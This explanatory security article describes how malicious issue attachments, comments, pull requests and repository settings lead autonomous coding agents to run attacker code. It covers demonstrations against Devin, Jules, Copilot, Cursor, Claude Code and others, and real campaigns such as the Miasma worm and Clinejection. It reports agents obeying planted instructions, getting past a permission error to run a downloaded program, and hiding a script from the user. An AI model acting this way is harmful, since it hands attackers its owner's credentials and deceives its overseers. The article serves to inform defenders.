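# Untrusted files from issue comments and autonomous coding agents: how the attack works and how to limit it

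## Issues, attachments and the agents that act on them

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a task, edits files and runs commands in a software project. Much of its work starts from bug reports, which almost anyone can write on a public project. Reporters often attach files, usually for good reasons, and an agent working on the bug may download, build or run them. An attacker can therefore post a malicious file, describe it as a bug fix, and wait for an agent to run it with whatever access the agent's owner has given it.

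An artifact is any file that is not plain reviewed source code, such as a binary, archive, package, image or test fixture (a sample file that a test reads). A disguised fix is an artifact that someone builds to do harm and offers as a bug fix.

### Who can write to a project

GitHub hosts software projects, each in a repository that holds the project's files and their history. An issue is a discussion thread for tracking a bug, a proposed improvement or another request. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access can open an issue if the repository's owner has enabled them, and for a public repository that means anyone with an account. A comment is a reply in a thread, and Nakibly and Babo (2026) note in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that anyone who can see the repository can post one.

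A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. Outsiders cannot write to the project's own repository, so they make a copy, called a fork, change it and ask the maintainers to merge the changes. GitHub's *About collaborative development models* explains that anyone with read access can fork a repository if its owner allows it. The maintainer's decision whether to merge is a trust boundary, a point where material from a less trusted source must pass a check before it gains more access. But people, agents and test machines can all open the proposed files before that decision.

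Owners can narrow these rights. In 2026 GitHub added an option to let only collaborators, meaning people with write access, open pull requests, though everyone else can still comment on them (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). It added the same option for issues in June (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026), and in August it also exempted people who sort issues without having write access (GitHub, *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). An administrator has to turn the issue restriction on (Visual Studio Magazine, *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*, 2026), so an ordinary public project still accepts issues from strangers.

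GitHub also labels each comment with an author association, which is the poster's relation to the repository, such as owner, member, collaborator, contributor or none. GitHub defines a contributor as someone who has previously committed to the repository, so one accepted spelling correction can be enough to earn that label. The author association gives no information about the attached file.

### Attachments and reproducers

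Anyone writing an issue or comment in the browser can drag a file into the text box. GitHub uploads it at once and inserts a link, and if the repository is public, anyone can download the file without logging in. Images and video work everywhere. GitHub's *Attaching files* lists these further types for comments on issues, pull requests and discussions:

- PDF, rich text, Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files, including macro-enabled spreadsheets (.xlsm)
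- plain text, Markdown, logs, CSV and JSON
- source code and scripts, among them Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C, C++, C#, PHP, SQL and shell scripts, along with HTML, CSS, XML and YAML
- patches, memory dumps, program databases, CPU profiles, diagrams and Jupyter notebooks
- .zip, .gz and .tgz archives
- e-mail files, debug logs, additional image formats and audio

The size limit is 25 MB for everything except images and video. The list of allowed file types leaves out native program formats such as .exe, but it includes .zip archives, which can hold any kind of program, and shell scripts, which can run as they are. A writer can also link to a file on another site, where GitHub's limits do not apply. *How GitHub Handles Attachments in Issues, PRs, Discussions, and Wikis*, a blog post by rehababotalep, found that GitHub stores attachments outside the Git repository, so they do not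 appear among the changed files that a reviewer inspects in a pull request.

Most of these file types are allowed because people need them for debugging. GitHub added Python files, shell scripts and many others to make code, data and logs easier to share, according to its *Expanded file type support for attachments across issues, pull requests, and discussions* (2025). IT Brief UK reports that structured issue forms now accept uploads too, one of several changes that GitHub attributes to repeated requests from maintainers.

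The most useful attachment is often a reproducer, a file or small project that lets other people trigger the bug. Bugs tend to depend on a particular input or combination of settings, so a maintainer can do very little with a report that only says a program crashes on some images. With one of those images, the maintainer can see the crash, find the code responsible and check that the fix works. The project may also keep the file as a permanent test. Agents now reproduce bugs too, and *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) lists this task alongside program repair and environment setup.

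A blanket ban on strangers' files would therefore block legitimate files that reproduce bugs. Such a file may well be a binary, the reporter may have malformed it on purpose, and it is meant to be opened or run. All of this is also true of a hostile file. The case for accepting a fix in the same form is much weaker. A change to source code can be sent as text that a reviewer can read, so a maintainer seldom needs a compiled program or a password-protected archive from a stranger to repair a bug.

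### One bug, from report to pull request

On GitHub, triage agents label, sort or deduplicate new issues, and code review agents comment on pull requests. Other agents work inside continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing a project when someone proposes a change. The machine that does this is called a CI runner. According to GitHub, a typical runner copies the repository, installs testing software and runs commands that evaluate the code. GitHub supplies hosted runners, most of which are new virtual machines, and projects can also provide their own. Nakibly and Babo observe that the runner's environment often includes access tokens, digital keys that let a program act on the repository.

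Suppose a user of an image library reports that it crashes on one photograph and attaches an archive containing the photograph and a short script. A maintainer assigns the issue to a coding agent. Products differ in the details and the order, but the run goes roughly as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Can outside material enter? | Does code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the thread | Takes in the report and any comments it can see | Yes: text from whoever posted | No |
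| Fetch linked material | Downloads and unpacks the archive, opens linked pages | Yes: files and web text | Only the download and unpacking tools |
| Install dependencies | Adds the packages that the project needs | Yes: packages from public registries | Yes: many packages run a script on installation |
| Reproduce the fault | Builds the project and runs the reporter's script on the photograph | Yes: whatever the script prints or downloads | Yes: project and script |
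| Edit | Changes the source | Indirectly: earlier reading shapes the change | Usually not |
| Test | Builds again, runs tests and code checkers | Yes: fixtures or settings copied from the thread | Yes |
| Open a pull request | Submits the change and describes it | Yes: later comments may reach the agent | Yes, if CI starts |

An execution path is any way a file's contents can come to run. An agent can launch the file directly, but it can also run the contents by installing, building or testing a project, or by using a tool that reads the file as configuration.

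GitHub's own product, Copilot cloud agent, follows this outline except that it opens a draft pull request near the start and adds to it during the session, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. The session runs in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, where the agent can explore the code, edit it and run tests. If nobody has prepared that environment, the agent may work out the dependencies by trial and error, which GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls slow. This is also a security weakness, because a comment that names a package as the missing dependency could influence what the agent tries next. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes a comparable option, in which Cursor's agent installs the dependencies and verifies the environment.

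The run is less orderly than it looks in the table. Joos and Pradel describe a cycle in which the model reasons about the next step and selects a tool, the tool runs, and the agent adds the output to the record that the model reads in the next round. An error message from the reporter's script therefore also brings outside text to the model, after the agent has finished reading the thread.

A maintainer decides whether to assign the issue, and someone reviews the pull request at the end, but nearly all the execution happens between these two checks. A careful reviewer can keep a bad change out of the project, but by then the reporter's script has already run on the agent's machine. Some runs also lack the first check. Many triage agents can start automatically when someone opens an issue, and Copilot users can set up automations that do the same. By default, those Copilot automations ignore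 events from users without write access, though the owner can change this.

### Instructions, files and shell commands

Material in a thread can do harm in three ways that discussions of agent security often run together.

Text can contain instructions for the model, but they take effect only if a model reads them and uses one of its tools to follow them. The writer can also hide them from people in HTML comments, which are notes inside the text of a post that GitHub never displays. Nakibly and Babo point out that most agents receive the raw text in full. The maintainer's agent can therefore read instructions that the maintainer doesn't see.

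Once something launches a file, the computer executes its contents whether or not a model has examined them. Joos and Pradel planted harmless-looking tests in a repository, so that the attack started when an agent ran them as part of its normal work. The agent's record of its actions may contain only a routine test command. Of 340 attacks attempted by this and three other routes against an unsupervised agent, 99.41% achieved their harmful effect. The researchers placed the harmful material where the agent would encounter it, so the figure does not measure how often real attackers get that far. Files can also run without an agent. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that some automatic workflows expose a repository to compromise when they fetch the code of an untrusted pull request.

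Issue text can also end up inside a shell command. A workflow is a list of automated steps written by a project's maintainers, and one step might check the title of every new pull request. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that the automation system first copies the title into a small shell script and then runs the script. If the title contains a quotation mark in the right place, the shell ends the quoted text there and treats what follows as a command. Bodies, labels, branch names and e-mail addresses can cause the same fault. This attack involves no language model, and the weakness is older than coding agents. GitHub counts this kind of injection among the most common vulnerabilities in its repositories.

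An attacker can combine these attacks, but their remedies differ. A comment might get an agent to download an archive, and a program in the archive might do the damage. Removing hidden text from issues does not stop a malicious test file, and a model that reliably ignores planted instructions may still run a program it never inspected. Neither precaution fixes a workflow that pastes issue titles into a shell command.

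### How an outsider borrows the agent's access

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while working, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads in one stream of text, and Nakibly and Babo stress that models have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Training can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it can't rule this out.

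The attack works because the agent can do things that the attacker cannot. A stranger who opens an issue has no permission to change the repository or read its secret tokens, but the agent that processes the issue may have both permissions. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Issues and pull requests are well suited to the attack because outsiders write them and the maintainers' own agents read them. Maintainers write a project's README file, its introductory page, so a hostile one mainly endangers visitors whose agents read it.

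A hostile file uses the agent's access more directly, because a program that an agent launches normally inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker only has to deceive the model into running it. Joos and Pradel assume an agent with broad power to read and write files, execute code and use the network, in an environment that contains passwords and API keys. On a developer's own computer, these may include credentials for unrelated services.

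Vendors do restrict this access. GitHub lets only users with write access start Copilot cloud agent, and it hides other people's comments from the agent. It also filters hidden text, confines the agent's changes to a single branch and limits its internet access. However, the rule about comments does not cover the issue itself. The text of an assigned issue becomes part of the agent's prompt, and a maintainer may well assign an issue that a stranger wrote.

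### Four defences

Recognition relies on the model, a scanner or a person to identify a harmful file or instruction before the agent acts on it. Exclusion keeps outsiders' files and text away from the agent, or at least from any agent with valuable access. Containment confines any bad file that does run to a sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. Proof of origin admits a file only if it has acceptable provenance, which is verifiable information, such as a signature, about who built it, from which source and by which process.

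## How a posted file comes to run

A file attached to an issue is harmless while it stays on GitHub's servers. An attacker who posts one can do damage, such as stealing passwords or altering a program, only after an agent reads the post, downloads the file, unpacks it if it is an archive, and runs something inside it.

The agent fetches the file if it seems useful for the task and the network settings allow the download. Unpacking an archive normally just writes files to disk, but it recreates the whole folder, including subfolders that many file browsers hide. On Linux and macOS, it can also restore the permission that lets the system run a file as a program, which a program downloaded on its own usually lacks.

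The effect of running the file depends on what the agent's machine can reach. Researchers who demonstrate these attacks often aim for a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's server and accepts commands from the attacker.

There are five main execution paths:

| Execution path | What starts the attacker's code | What the model has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct launch | The agent starts a downloaded program or script | To run that file |
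| Installation | A package manager runs a package's own setup code | To install the project's requirements |
| Build | A build tool runs commands in the build files, or the application loads an altered library | To build or start the project |
| Test | The project's test command starts the attacker's program | To run the tests |
| Configuration | The agent, an editor or Git reads a setting that names a program, and starts it | Often nothing, because opening the folder is enough |

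A model can refuse to launch a strange program. On the other paths, the model at most chooses an ordinary action, and other software then starts the attacker's code. One request can also open several paths. *ZitPit* (2026), which proposes a checkpoint for outside software, describes a developer who asks an agent to set up a repository. The agent may immediately copy the repository, open stored project notes, connect helper programs and evaluate the workspace's configuration.

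### Direct launch

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested a series of coding agents in 2025 and published the results that August on his blog, Embrace The Red. One post, *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, describes an attack on Devin, an agent made by Cognition. Rehberger wrote a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool for debugging and linked to a web page he controlled, then asked Devin to look into the issue.

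Devin followed the link and downloaded a Linux program from the page. It tried to run the program in a terminal but got a permission error. Devin then opened another terminal, made the file executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server and gave him remote control of Devin's machine.

Rehberger sent the agent to an outside page because he found this more reliable, though Devin also followed fairly complex instructions he had placed in an issue. Devin often cancelled the program soon after starting it, so he set up his server to send commands as soon as the program connected. He says secrets could then leave the machine within milliseconds, so they may already be gone by the time the agent stops the program.

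Jules, Google's coding agent, shows a plan before it starts work, which should give the user a chance to object. In Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Rehberger describes asking Jules to explore an issue that contained hostile instructions. Jules wrote a plan that included the malicious steps, and when nobody responded, the system approved the plan automatically. Jules then downloaded and ran a malicious program. The wait before automatic approval was 20 seconds at first, and Google later raised it to 120. Jules also asked for approval only at the start of a session, so later tasks in the same conversation ran without a new plan. A user could start the agent by adding a label to an issue, and its machine had unrestricted internet access.

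Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes a test of OpenHands, an open-source agent from All Hands AI, in which the prompt only told the agent to load a website. The page contained instructions to download and run a program, and OpenHands carried them out. Rehberger had used the same page against an Anthropic agent, and to attack OpenHands he changed only the program it delivered.

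The vendors' responses were limited:

- Rehberger reported the Devin attack to Cognition on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days, but more than 120 days later it had not answered his questions about a fix.
- He shared the Jules findings with Google in May 2025. His post mentions the longer approval delay but gives no reply from Google.
- All Hands AI received its report on 13 March 2025 and acknowledged it on 30 March after two reminders. It did not reply to his inquiry in June, and he published in August.

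Rehberger recorded no fix for any of the three. His posts describe the products as they were in mid-2025, so they can't show how current versions behave. They describe successful demonstrations by one skilled attacker and give no success rates, although he says such attacks often worked on the first attempt.

OpenAI's Codex had a safer default. When OpenAI added internet access to the cloud version in June 2025, it left the access off unless the user enabled it. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* found that an attacker could still hijack Codex through an issue once a user turned access on.

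### Installing a dependency

Some agents refuse to run a suspicious download. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which summarises work the company presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, compares two ways of getting the same malicious script onto a developer's computer. The researchers created a fake Python library as the target. They first opened an issue in which they claimed that the library's Windows support was broken and that a particular command would reproduce the error. The command actually downloaded and ran the script.

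The researchers asked the demonstration version of Anthropic's Computer Use Agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots, to help with the project's open issues. The agent found the command and ran it. Anthropic had released this version with a warning about prompt injection and advice to use it only in an isolated environment. When given the same issue, Cursor warned the user about the remote code and refused to continue.

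The researchers then moved the download into the setup code of a small Python package. They opened a pull request that added the package to the library's dependencies, and asked Cursor to review the open pull requests. Cursor switched to the proposed version of the project and installed its dependencies to test the changes. The installer ran the package's setup code, which gave the researchers a reverse shell on the developer's computer.

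Cursor's refusal was useful, but the command it refused was visible in the issue. In the pull request, the visible action was a standard installation command, which an agent may run many times a day. The user had only asked for a review, which many people would take to mean reading the code. Cursor's system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, also encouraged it to consult issues and pull requests for information about the project. The researchers had switched on Cursor's auto-run feature. Without it, a user approving each command would have had one chance to stop the installation, if they knew that installing a package can run code.

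An attacker can also use the agent to add a dependency that runs much later, on other machines. Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated this against GitHub Copilot in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* in August 2025. The attacker opens an issue asking for a small web application to support Spanish and French, a reasonable-looking request that gives Copilot a reason to add a translation package. The issue also contains text that people can't see on the page. This text imitates an earlier conversation in which the agent agreed to run a supposed security script and not mention it to the user.

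Copilot downloaded and ran the script when it installed the translation package. The script changed the project's lockfile, a generated list of the exact version and download address of each package the project uses. It replaced one legitimate package's address with the address of a version containing a backdoor. Once the maintainer merged the pull request and deployed the new version, the attacker could send commands to the application through ordinary web requests.

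The attacker's code therefore runs twice, first on Copilot's temporary machine and later in the finished application. Deleting the temporary machine after the session doesn't prevent the second run. Lockfiles usually also contain hashes for checking downloads, but these offer little protection when the attacker's script wrote the entry.

Copilot's filter for hidden text and its limits on internet access did not stop the attack. The filter removed HTML comments, but Trail of Bits hid its text inside the code for a picture, and the filter let part of that code through. The list of approved download addresses included GitHub's file-hosting service, where anyone can publish a script. Trail of Bits does not report a response from GitHub, and its demonstration doesn't show whether the method still works.

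Trail of Bits expected the change to pass human review because programmers rarely check lockfiles, let alone each address in them. It offers no data for this, but a reviewer would have to notice one wrong address in a generated file that can run to thousands of lines.

### Building and testing

Starting an application can run hostile code even if every package in it is legitimate. Microsoft describes attacks on human developers in which the attacker had altered the project's copy of a common JavaScript library. When the developer started the development server, the altered library decoded a web address, fetched more code from it and ran that code in memory. An agent that started the same application to reproduce a bug would trigger the same steps.

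Build files can also contain commands. In June 2026 attackers used one to spread Miasma, a self-copying program, or worm, that steals credentials and uses them to reach more projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that in one branch of the attack, the attackers published malicious versions of 57 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Some security scanners look for installation scripts in a package's manifest, the file that describes the package. The attackers left that part of the manifest unchanged and added a 157-byte build file. When npm's installer finds such a file and no custom installation script, it starts a build tool, which runs any command embedded in the file while reading it.

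The other branch went directly into source repositories. On 3 June someone pushed the same change to five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. The change added a 4.3 MB program and set the project's test command to run it, so any developer, agent or CI runner that ran the tests in the usual way would have started the worm. The description called the change a dependency update, but it added no dependencies.

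The attacker also marked the change so that GitHub would not test it automatically, which SafeDep interprets as a way to attract less attention. The test command would then not run until a person or agent next used it, which an agent fixing a bug is quite likely to do.

SafeDep found 123 repositories containing the worm's configuration files. One was an official Microsoft project, which the attacker had accessed with a contributor's stolen token. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub's code search covers only the main version of each project. SafeDep's later scan, *Miasma Worm*, found that most of the infected repositories were still live. These figures don't measure how many agents ran the program.

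SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker behind Miasma got in, but the evidence pointed to a stolen token with permission to change the repositories. Although Miasma did not arrive as a stranger's attachment, the same test command would work in a disguised fix, such as a pull request or an attached sample project, which an outsider can supply without stealing anything.

### Settings that run on opening

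Miasma could also run without the tests, because the same change included settings for four development tools. The settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, were hooks, which run a command at a fixed point, such as the start of a session. A similar setting made the editor VS Code run the worm when someone opened the folder, whether or not an agent was involved. The Cursor file contained an instruction for the model to run the worm as part of setting up the project, so in Cursor the attack still depended on the model complying.

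SafeDep points out that copying an infected repository with Git is safe, but opening it in one of these tools is not. The list of tools may grow, because published code that purports to be Miasma's own targets 15 coding tools, according to Dataminr.

Many agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they load its settings. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes TrustFall, the security company Adversa AI's research on an attack that relies on the user saying yes. The attack uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to communicate with helper programs such as database connectors. A project can include a file that lists its helpers, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI all start the listed programs after the user accepts the trust prompt. The default answer in all four is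 yes.

The helper runs with the user's permissions before the model does any reasoning. Gemini CLI lists the helpers by name, while Copilot CLI's prompt doesn't mention them. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code this way and let the user trust the folder with helpers disabled, but Anthropic removed that option.

Nobody is present on a CI runner to answer a prompt, and Claude Code shows none when it runs there through Anthropic's official GitHub Action. An outsider can put a malicious helper in a pull request, and it starts as soon as the action runs on that version of the project. Adversa AI demonstrated this by sending the runner's environment variables, which often include access tokens, to an outside address. The attack requires neither a maintainer's mistake during review nor a model that follows hostile instructions.

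Vendors can add a separate check for the most obvious settings that run code, but other settings may also run it. Codex asks the user to review each hook before it can run. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) therefore looked for ways to run code without a hook, and found that Codex started a project's MCP helper as soon as the user trusted the folder. In Claude Code, the researchers changed the list of folders the system searches for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup to gather information about the project, and with the altered list it instead ran a file named "git" from the repository. That file could then call the real Git, so the session continued normally. Both attacks worked after the user trusted the project and before they typed a request.

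Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Cursor's command-line agent. A copied repository could run commands before the user had answered the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. Cursor changed the pre-trust behaviour three days after receiving Manifold's report in July 2026, but it classified the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

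### Git settings inside an archive

Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps some settings in a hidden folder inside each local copy of a repository. Several of these settings specify a program for Git to run during routine operations. One of them specifies a helper that reports which files have changed. If an attacker puts a different program's name there, Git will run that program when it checks the project's status.

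Coding agents call Git frequently, often as soon as they open a folder. According to grith, a company that sells security software for such agents, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn on 1 September 2026, a set of eight findings that show how attackers can exploit this in seven coding agents. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that the attacker's program runs before any authentication or safety check. Patches were available for Goose, Claude Code and Cursor when Manifold published, but a second method still worked in Claude Code. Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable then.

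How the project arrives makes a large difference, because cloning a Git repository copies the files and their history but not the local settings. An archive of the whole project folder includes those settings. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), which describes a closely related flaw in another coding tool, confirms that the attacker needs an archive or some other way of copying the complete folder, such as a synchronised drive.

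This makes GitSpawn especially relevant to issue attachments. Someone who posts a reproducer may well compress the whole project folder, including the hidden settings. The maintainer's agent may then run the attacker's program when it first looks at the unpacked folder, even if the bug and all the reporter's source files are genuine.

Fixing these flaws one at a time has proved difficult. grith tested a protection that Git's developers introduced in 2022 and found that it did not stop an attack through the setting for the change-reporting helper. Clearing that setting before each call to Git did stop the attack, and grith says Claude Code now does this. But DeepSeek-Reasonix also cleared that setting, along with several others, and GitLab still found an attack that worked, using a filter, which is a program that Git can run to convert a file's contents before comparing versions.

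The attack on DeepSeek-Reasonix needed two files. One assigned a filter to a file in the project, and the other, which held the hidden settings, specified the program the filter would run. When the developer viewed the changes to the project file, Git ran the attacker's program twice, once for each version in the comparison. A project can give its filters any name, so the tool's makers could not block them with a fixed list of settings. They released a fix on 30 September 2026. GitLab says several other widely used agents have the same kind of flaw, and it is withholding the details until fixes are available.

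Forbidding agents to open archives and allowing them only to clone repositories would block the direct route. However, according to GitLab, an agent that is already following an attacker's instructions can still write the hostile setting into a repository that the developer cloned normally.

### When the error message gives the next step

Most of these attacks work better if the agent is good at solving problems on its own. Andre Hall and Miller Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, built a demonstration around this in June 2026. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how the user gives Claude Code a link to an unfamiliar repository and asks it to get the project running. The setup notes look normal. Claude Code installs the requirements and tries to use the program, which stops with an error message containing an instruction to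 initialise it first and the command for doing so.

Claude Code runs the command, which starts a script in the repository. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, where anyone who owns a domain can store short pieces of text. The attacker has stored an encoded command there, and the script runs whatever the lookup returns. This opens a reverse shell with the developer's permissions, while the terminal shows two ordinary messages reporting that setup has started and finished.

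Following an error message's instructions is normally the right thing to do. Developers write these messages to help users fix problems, and many legitimate programs need to be initialised before first use. A coding agent that stopped at every error would be of little use, because its user would have to do the repairs. The attacker exploits this by writing both the fault and the instructions for fixing it. The agent then has a practical reason to run the command, and when the error disappears, running it seems to have been correct.

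The timing helps the attacker too. An instruction in an issue to run an unknown program may look suspicious, as it did to Cursor in NVIDIA's test. In the 0DIN demonstration, the instruction appears in the output of a program the agent has just run, while the agent is looking for a solution. The command names part of the project that the user asked the agent to set up. To refuse, the agent would have to inspect the script behind the command and recognise the danger.

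Devin's permission error was slightly different, because the operating system produced it and Rehberger's issue did not need to explain how to fix it. A missing permission to run a file is a weak safeguard, but it gives a person a moment to ask where the file came from. Devin treated the error as a technical fault and made the file executable. Programmers routinely do this with legitimate scripts, so a blanket rule against it would interrupt much normal work.

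### What reading the files can miss

The repository in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration doesn't contain the final command, but it does contain the script that fetches text from the internet and runs it. An experienced reviewer who opened that script would have good reason to stop, even without knowing what the text would contain. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they say that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. The demonstration does show that a reviewer can't determine the program's effect from the repository alone, because the attacker can return a harmless record during an inspection and replace it afterwards without changing any file in the project.

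In other cases the harmful material is present but hard to find or understand. A compiled program can't be read as source code. Miasma's main file was a script, but it consisted of a single statement with more than a million encoded numbers, and the worm was encrypted inside it. SafeDep found three versions of this file across four accounts, so a scanner that looked for an exact copy of one would have missed the others. The file was also too large for GitHub's code search to index, so SafeDep located the infected repositories through the small configuration files that started it.

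Reviewers can read those configuration files but often skip them as personal editor settings. Git's local settings don't appear among the changed files in a pull request. Even a reviewer who knows where to look has to consider many combinations. In Datadog's attack on Claude Code, for example, the settings file contained only a list of folders, and the hostile program had the name of a familiar tool. Datadog provides a search for common settings of this kind, but warns that an empty result does not prove a project is safe.

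Reading every file before acting would help an agent catch some of these attacks, but it would not help when the tool starts the attacker's program before the model receives its first request. If a user asks the agent to check whether an attached project is safe, the project's code could already have run by the time the agent begins its answer.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will execute, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script downloads. This would have exposed their own attack to a user who understood what was on the screen. For the safeguard to work, the agent would also have to run exactly the text it had displayed. If the script looked up the DNS record again after the user's approval, the attacker could supply a different command.

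## What attackers have done so far

There is no known confirmed case of an autonomous agent downloading an archive from an issue comment and running it. Attackers have carried out the two parts of this attack separately. In 2024 they posted tens of thousands of comments to trick people into downloading malicious archives presented as bug fixes. By early 2026 they were also writing issues for agents to read, usually to obtain secrets or misuse the agent's permissions, but without attaching a file.

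Many of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, in which researchers used their own accounts and test projects. A demonstration shows that a method worked on a particular product at the time, but not that criminals use it. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how researchers extracted credentials from three vendors' agents, and SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* covers Novee Security's attacks through public issues. Neither shows that criminals use these methods. Demonstrations are sometimes hard to distinguish from criminal attacks, because some researchers test strangers' projects without asking.

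### Fake fixes for people

In 2024 a contributor to teloxide, a Rust library, reported five comments on GitHub issues that appeared to offer fixes. According to Techzine's *Tens of thousands of GitHub comments spread Lumma Stealer malware*, the comments told readers to download an archive from MediaFire, a public file-sharing site, open it with the password provided, and run the Windows program inside. The program was Lumma Stealer, malware that steals passwords, browser cookies, payment card details and cryptocurrency keys.

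Similar comments appeared on many unrelated projects. The news site BleepingComputer counted more than 29,000 in three days, according to *Beware of Malware Disguised as Fixes in GitHub Comments* (Constantinescu, 2024). GitHub deleted the comments as they appeared. Techzine considers it very likely that some people ran the program, and Constantinescu, who writes for the antivirus company Bitdefender, mentions numerous victims. Neither says how many people were affected, and the comment count measures only attempts.

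The password made the archive harder to detect, because a scanner usually can't inspect an encrypted archive without the password. Anyone reading the comment had it. The attackers also hosted the archive outside GitHub, where GitHub's rules on attachments didn't apply.

An agent could follow most of these instructions with ordinary tools, if its network settings allowed the download. The Windows program would not normally start on Linux, which some cloud agents use, but an attacker could supply a Linux version. Rehberger's test of Devin included the equivalent steps, including making the downloaded program executable. The attack is therefore not technically difficult, so there must be other reasons why no case is known. Criminals may already make enough by tricking people, or few agents with open internet access may read strangers' comments. It may also have happened without anyone noticing,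 since a download from a file-sharing site looks much the same whether a person or an agent requested it.

### Malware at a trusted address

Earlier in 2024, attackers found a way to make a malicious download look as if a well-known company had published it. ITPro's *Hackers have found yet another way to trick devs into downloading malware* explains that when anyone attached a file to a comment, GitHub generated a download address containing the name of the repository's owner. An attacker could attach malware to a comment on a Microsoft project and get a GitHub address with Microsoft's name in it.

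The attacker could also delete the comment, and the file would remain available. The maintainers then had no comment to report and no file in their repository to remove. ITPro found that they could do little except disable comments.

Sergei Frankoff, co-founder of the malware analysis company Open Analysis, said in a livestream on 27 March 2024 that attackers were already using this method. Three weeks later the security company McAfee reported that attackers were distributing the RedLine password stealer through the repository of vcpkg, Microsoft's tool for managing C++ libraries. The project's source code contained no reference to the files, because the attackers had uploaded them through the comment feature. The address showed only where someone had uploaded the file, but a user, or an agent with a list of approved download sites, could easily have taken it as evidence of who made the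 file.

GitHub has made some changes since, but much of this is still possible. In March 2024, Frankoff noticed that GitHub seemed to be restricting the types of file people could attach, though it still accepted ZIP archives, and it does so today. Its 2026 restrictions apply to opening issues and pull requests, whereas both 2024 campaigns used comments.

### Malicious skills and comments on ClawHub

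In early 2026, attackers used similar lures on people who run OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on its owner's computer and can run commands there. Users extend it with skills, which are small packages of instructions and sometimes scripts. They mostly get these from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The agent reads and follows a skill's instructions when it needs them.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had analysed more than 3,016 skills by 2 February. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that hundreds had malicious characteristics, although some of the dangerous skills were just badly written. One user had published 314 skills, all malicious, and described them as tools for tasks such as finance tracking and social media analysis.

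One of these was advertised as working with Yahoo Finance. Its setup instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected ZIP archive from an outside GitHub account and run the program inside. Mac users received a disguised script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, another infostealer. No antivirus program flagged the skill itself, because it contained almost no code and the harmful part was the instruction to download something else.

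This is close to a disguised fix aimed at an agent, since the archive is the same kind that attackers used in 2024 and an agent can also read the instructions. But VirusTotal describes instructions to users and does not document an agent fetching and running the archive on its own. The owner had also chosen to install the skill, which gives its instructions more authority than a stranger's comment.

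In another campaign, the attacker posted comments under popular, legitimate skills, including those for Trello and Slack. Each comment looked like a troubleshooting tip and contained an encoded command. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* says the command downloaded a loader, removed the marks that macOS uses to identify files from the internet, and installed Atomic Stealer. ClawHub had recently begun scanning skills with VirusTotal, but the scans did not include comments. Help Net Security expected this campaign to have fewer victims than earlier ones but gave no figure.

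### Cline: from an issue title to a bad release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that its makers say has five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent based on Claude Code. The triage agent started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, and it could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

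The researcher who discovered the weakness, adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, describes how one issue could lead to a malicious release of Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that resembles an error message. It says that the agent must install a helper package before it continues.
2. The agent installs the package. The package's address contains the name of Cline's own repository, but the files come from the attacker's fork. The package's setup script runs on the CI runner before the agent has any chance to inspect it.
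3. The script fills the repository's cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later runs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub makes room by deleting the entries that have gone unused longest, and the script puts altered files in their place.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a separate workflow builds Cline's nightly test version. It loads the altered files, which contain code that steals the tokens Cline uses to publish its software.
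5. The attacker publishes a malicious version under Cline's name. Tokens from the nightly workflow are enough, because the same publisher accounts and package cover the nightly and the ordinary releases.

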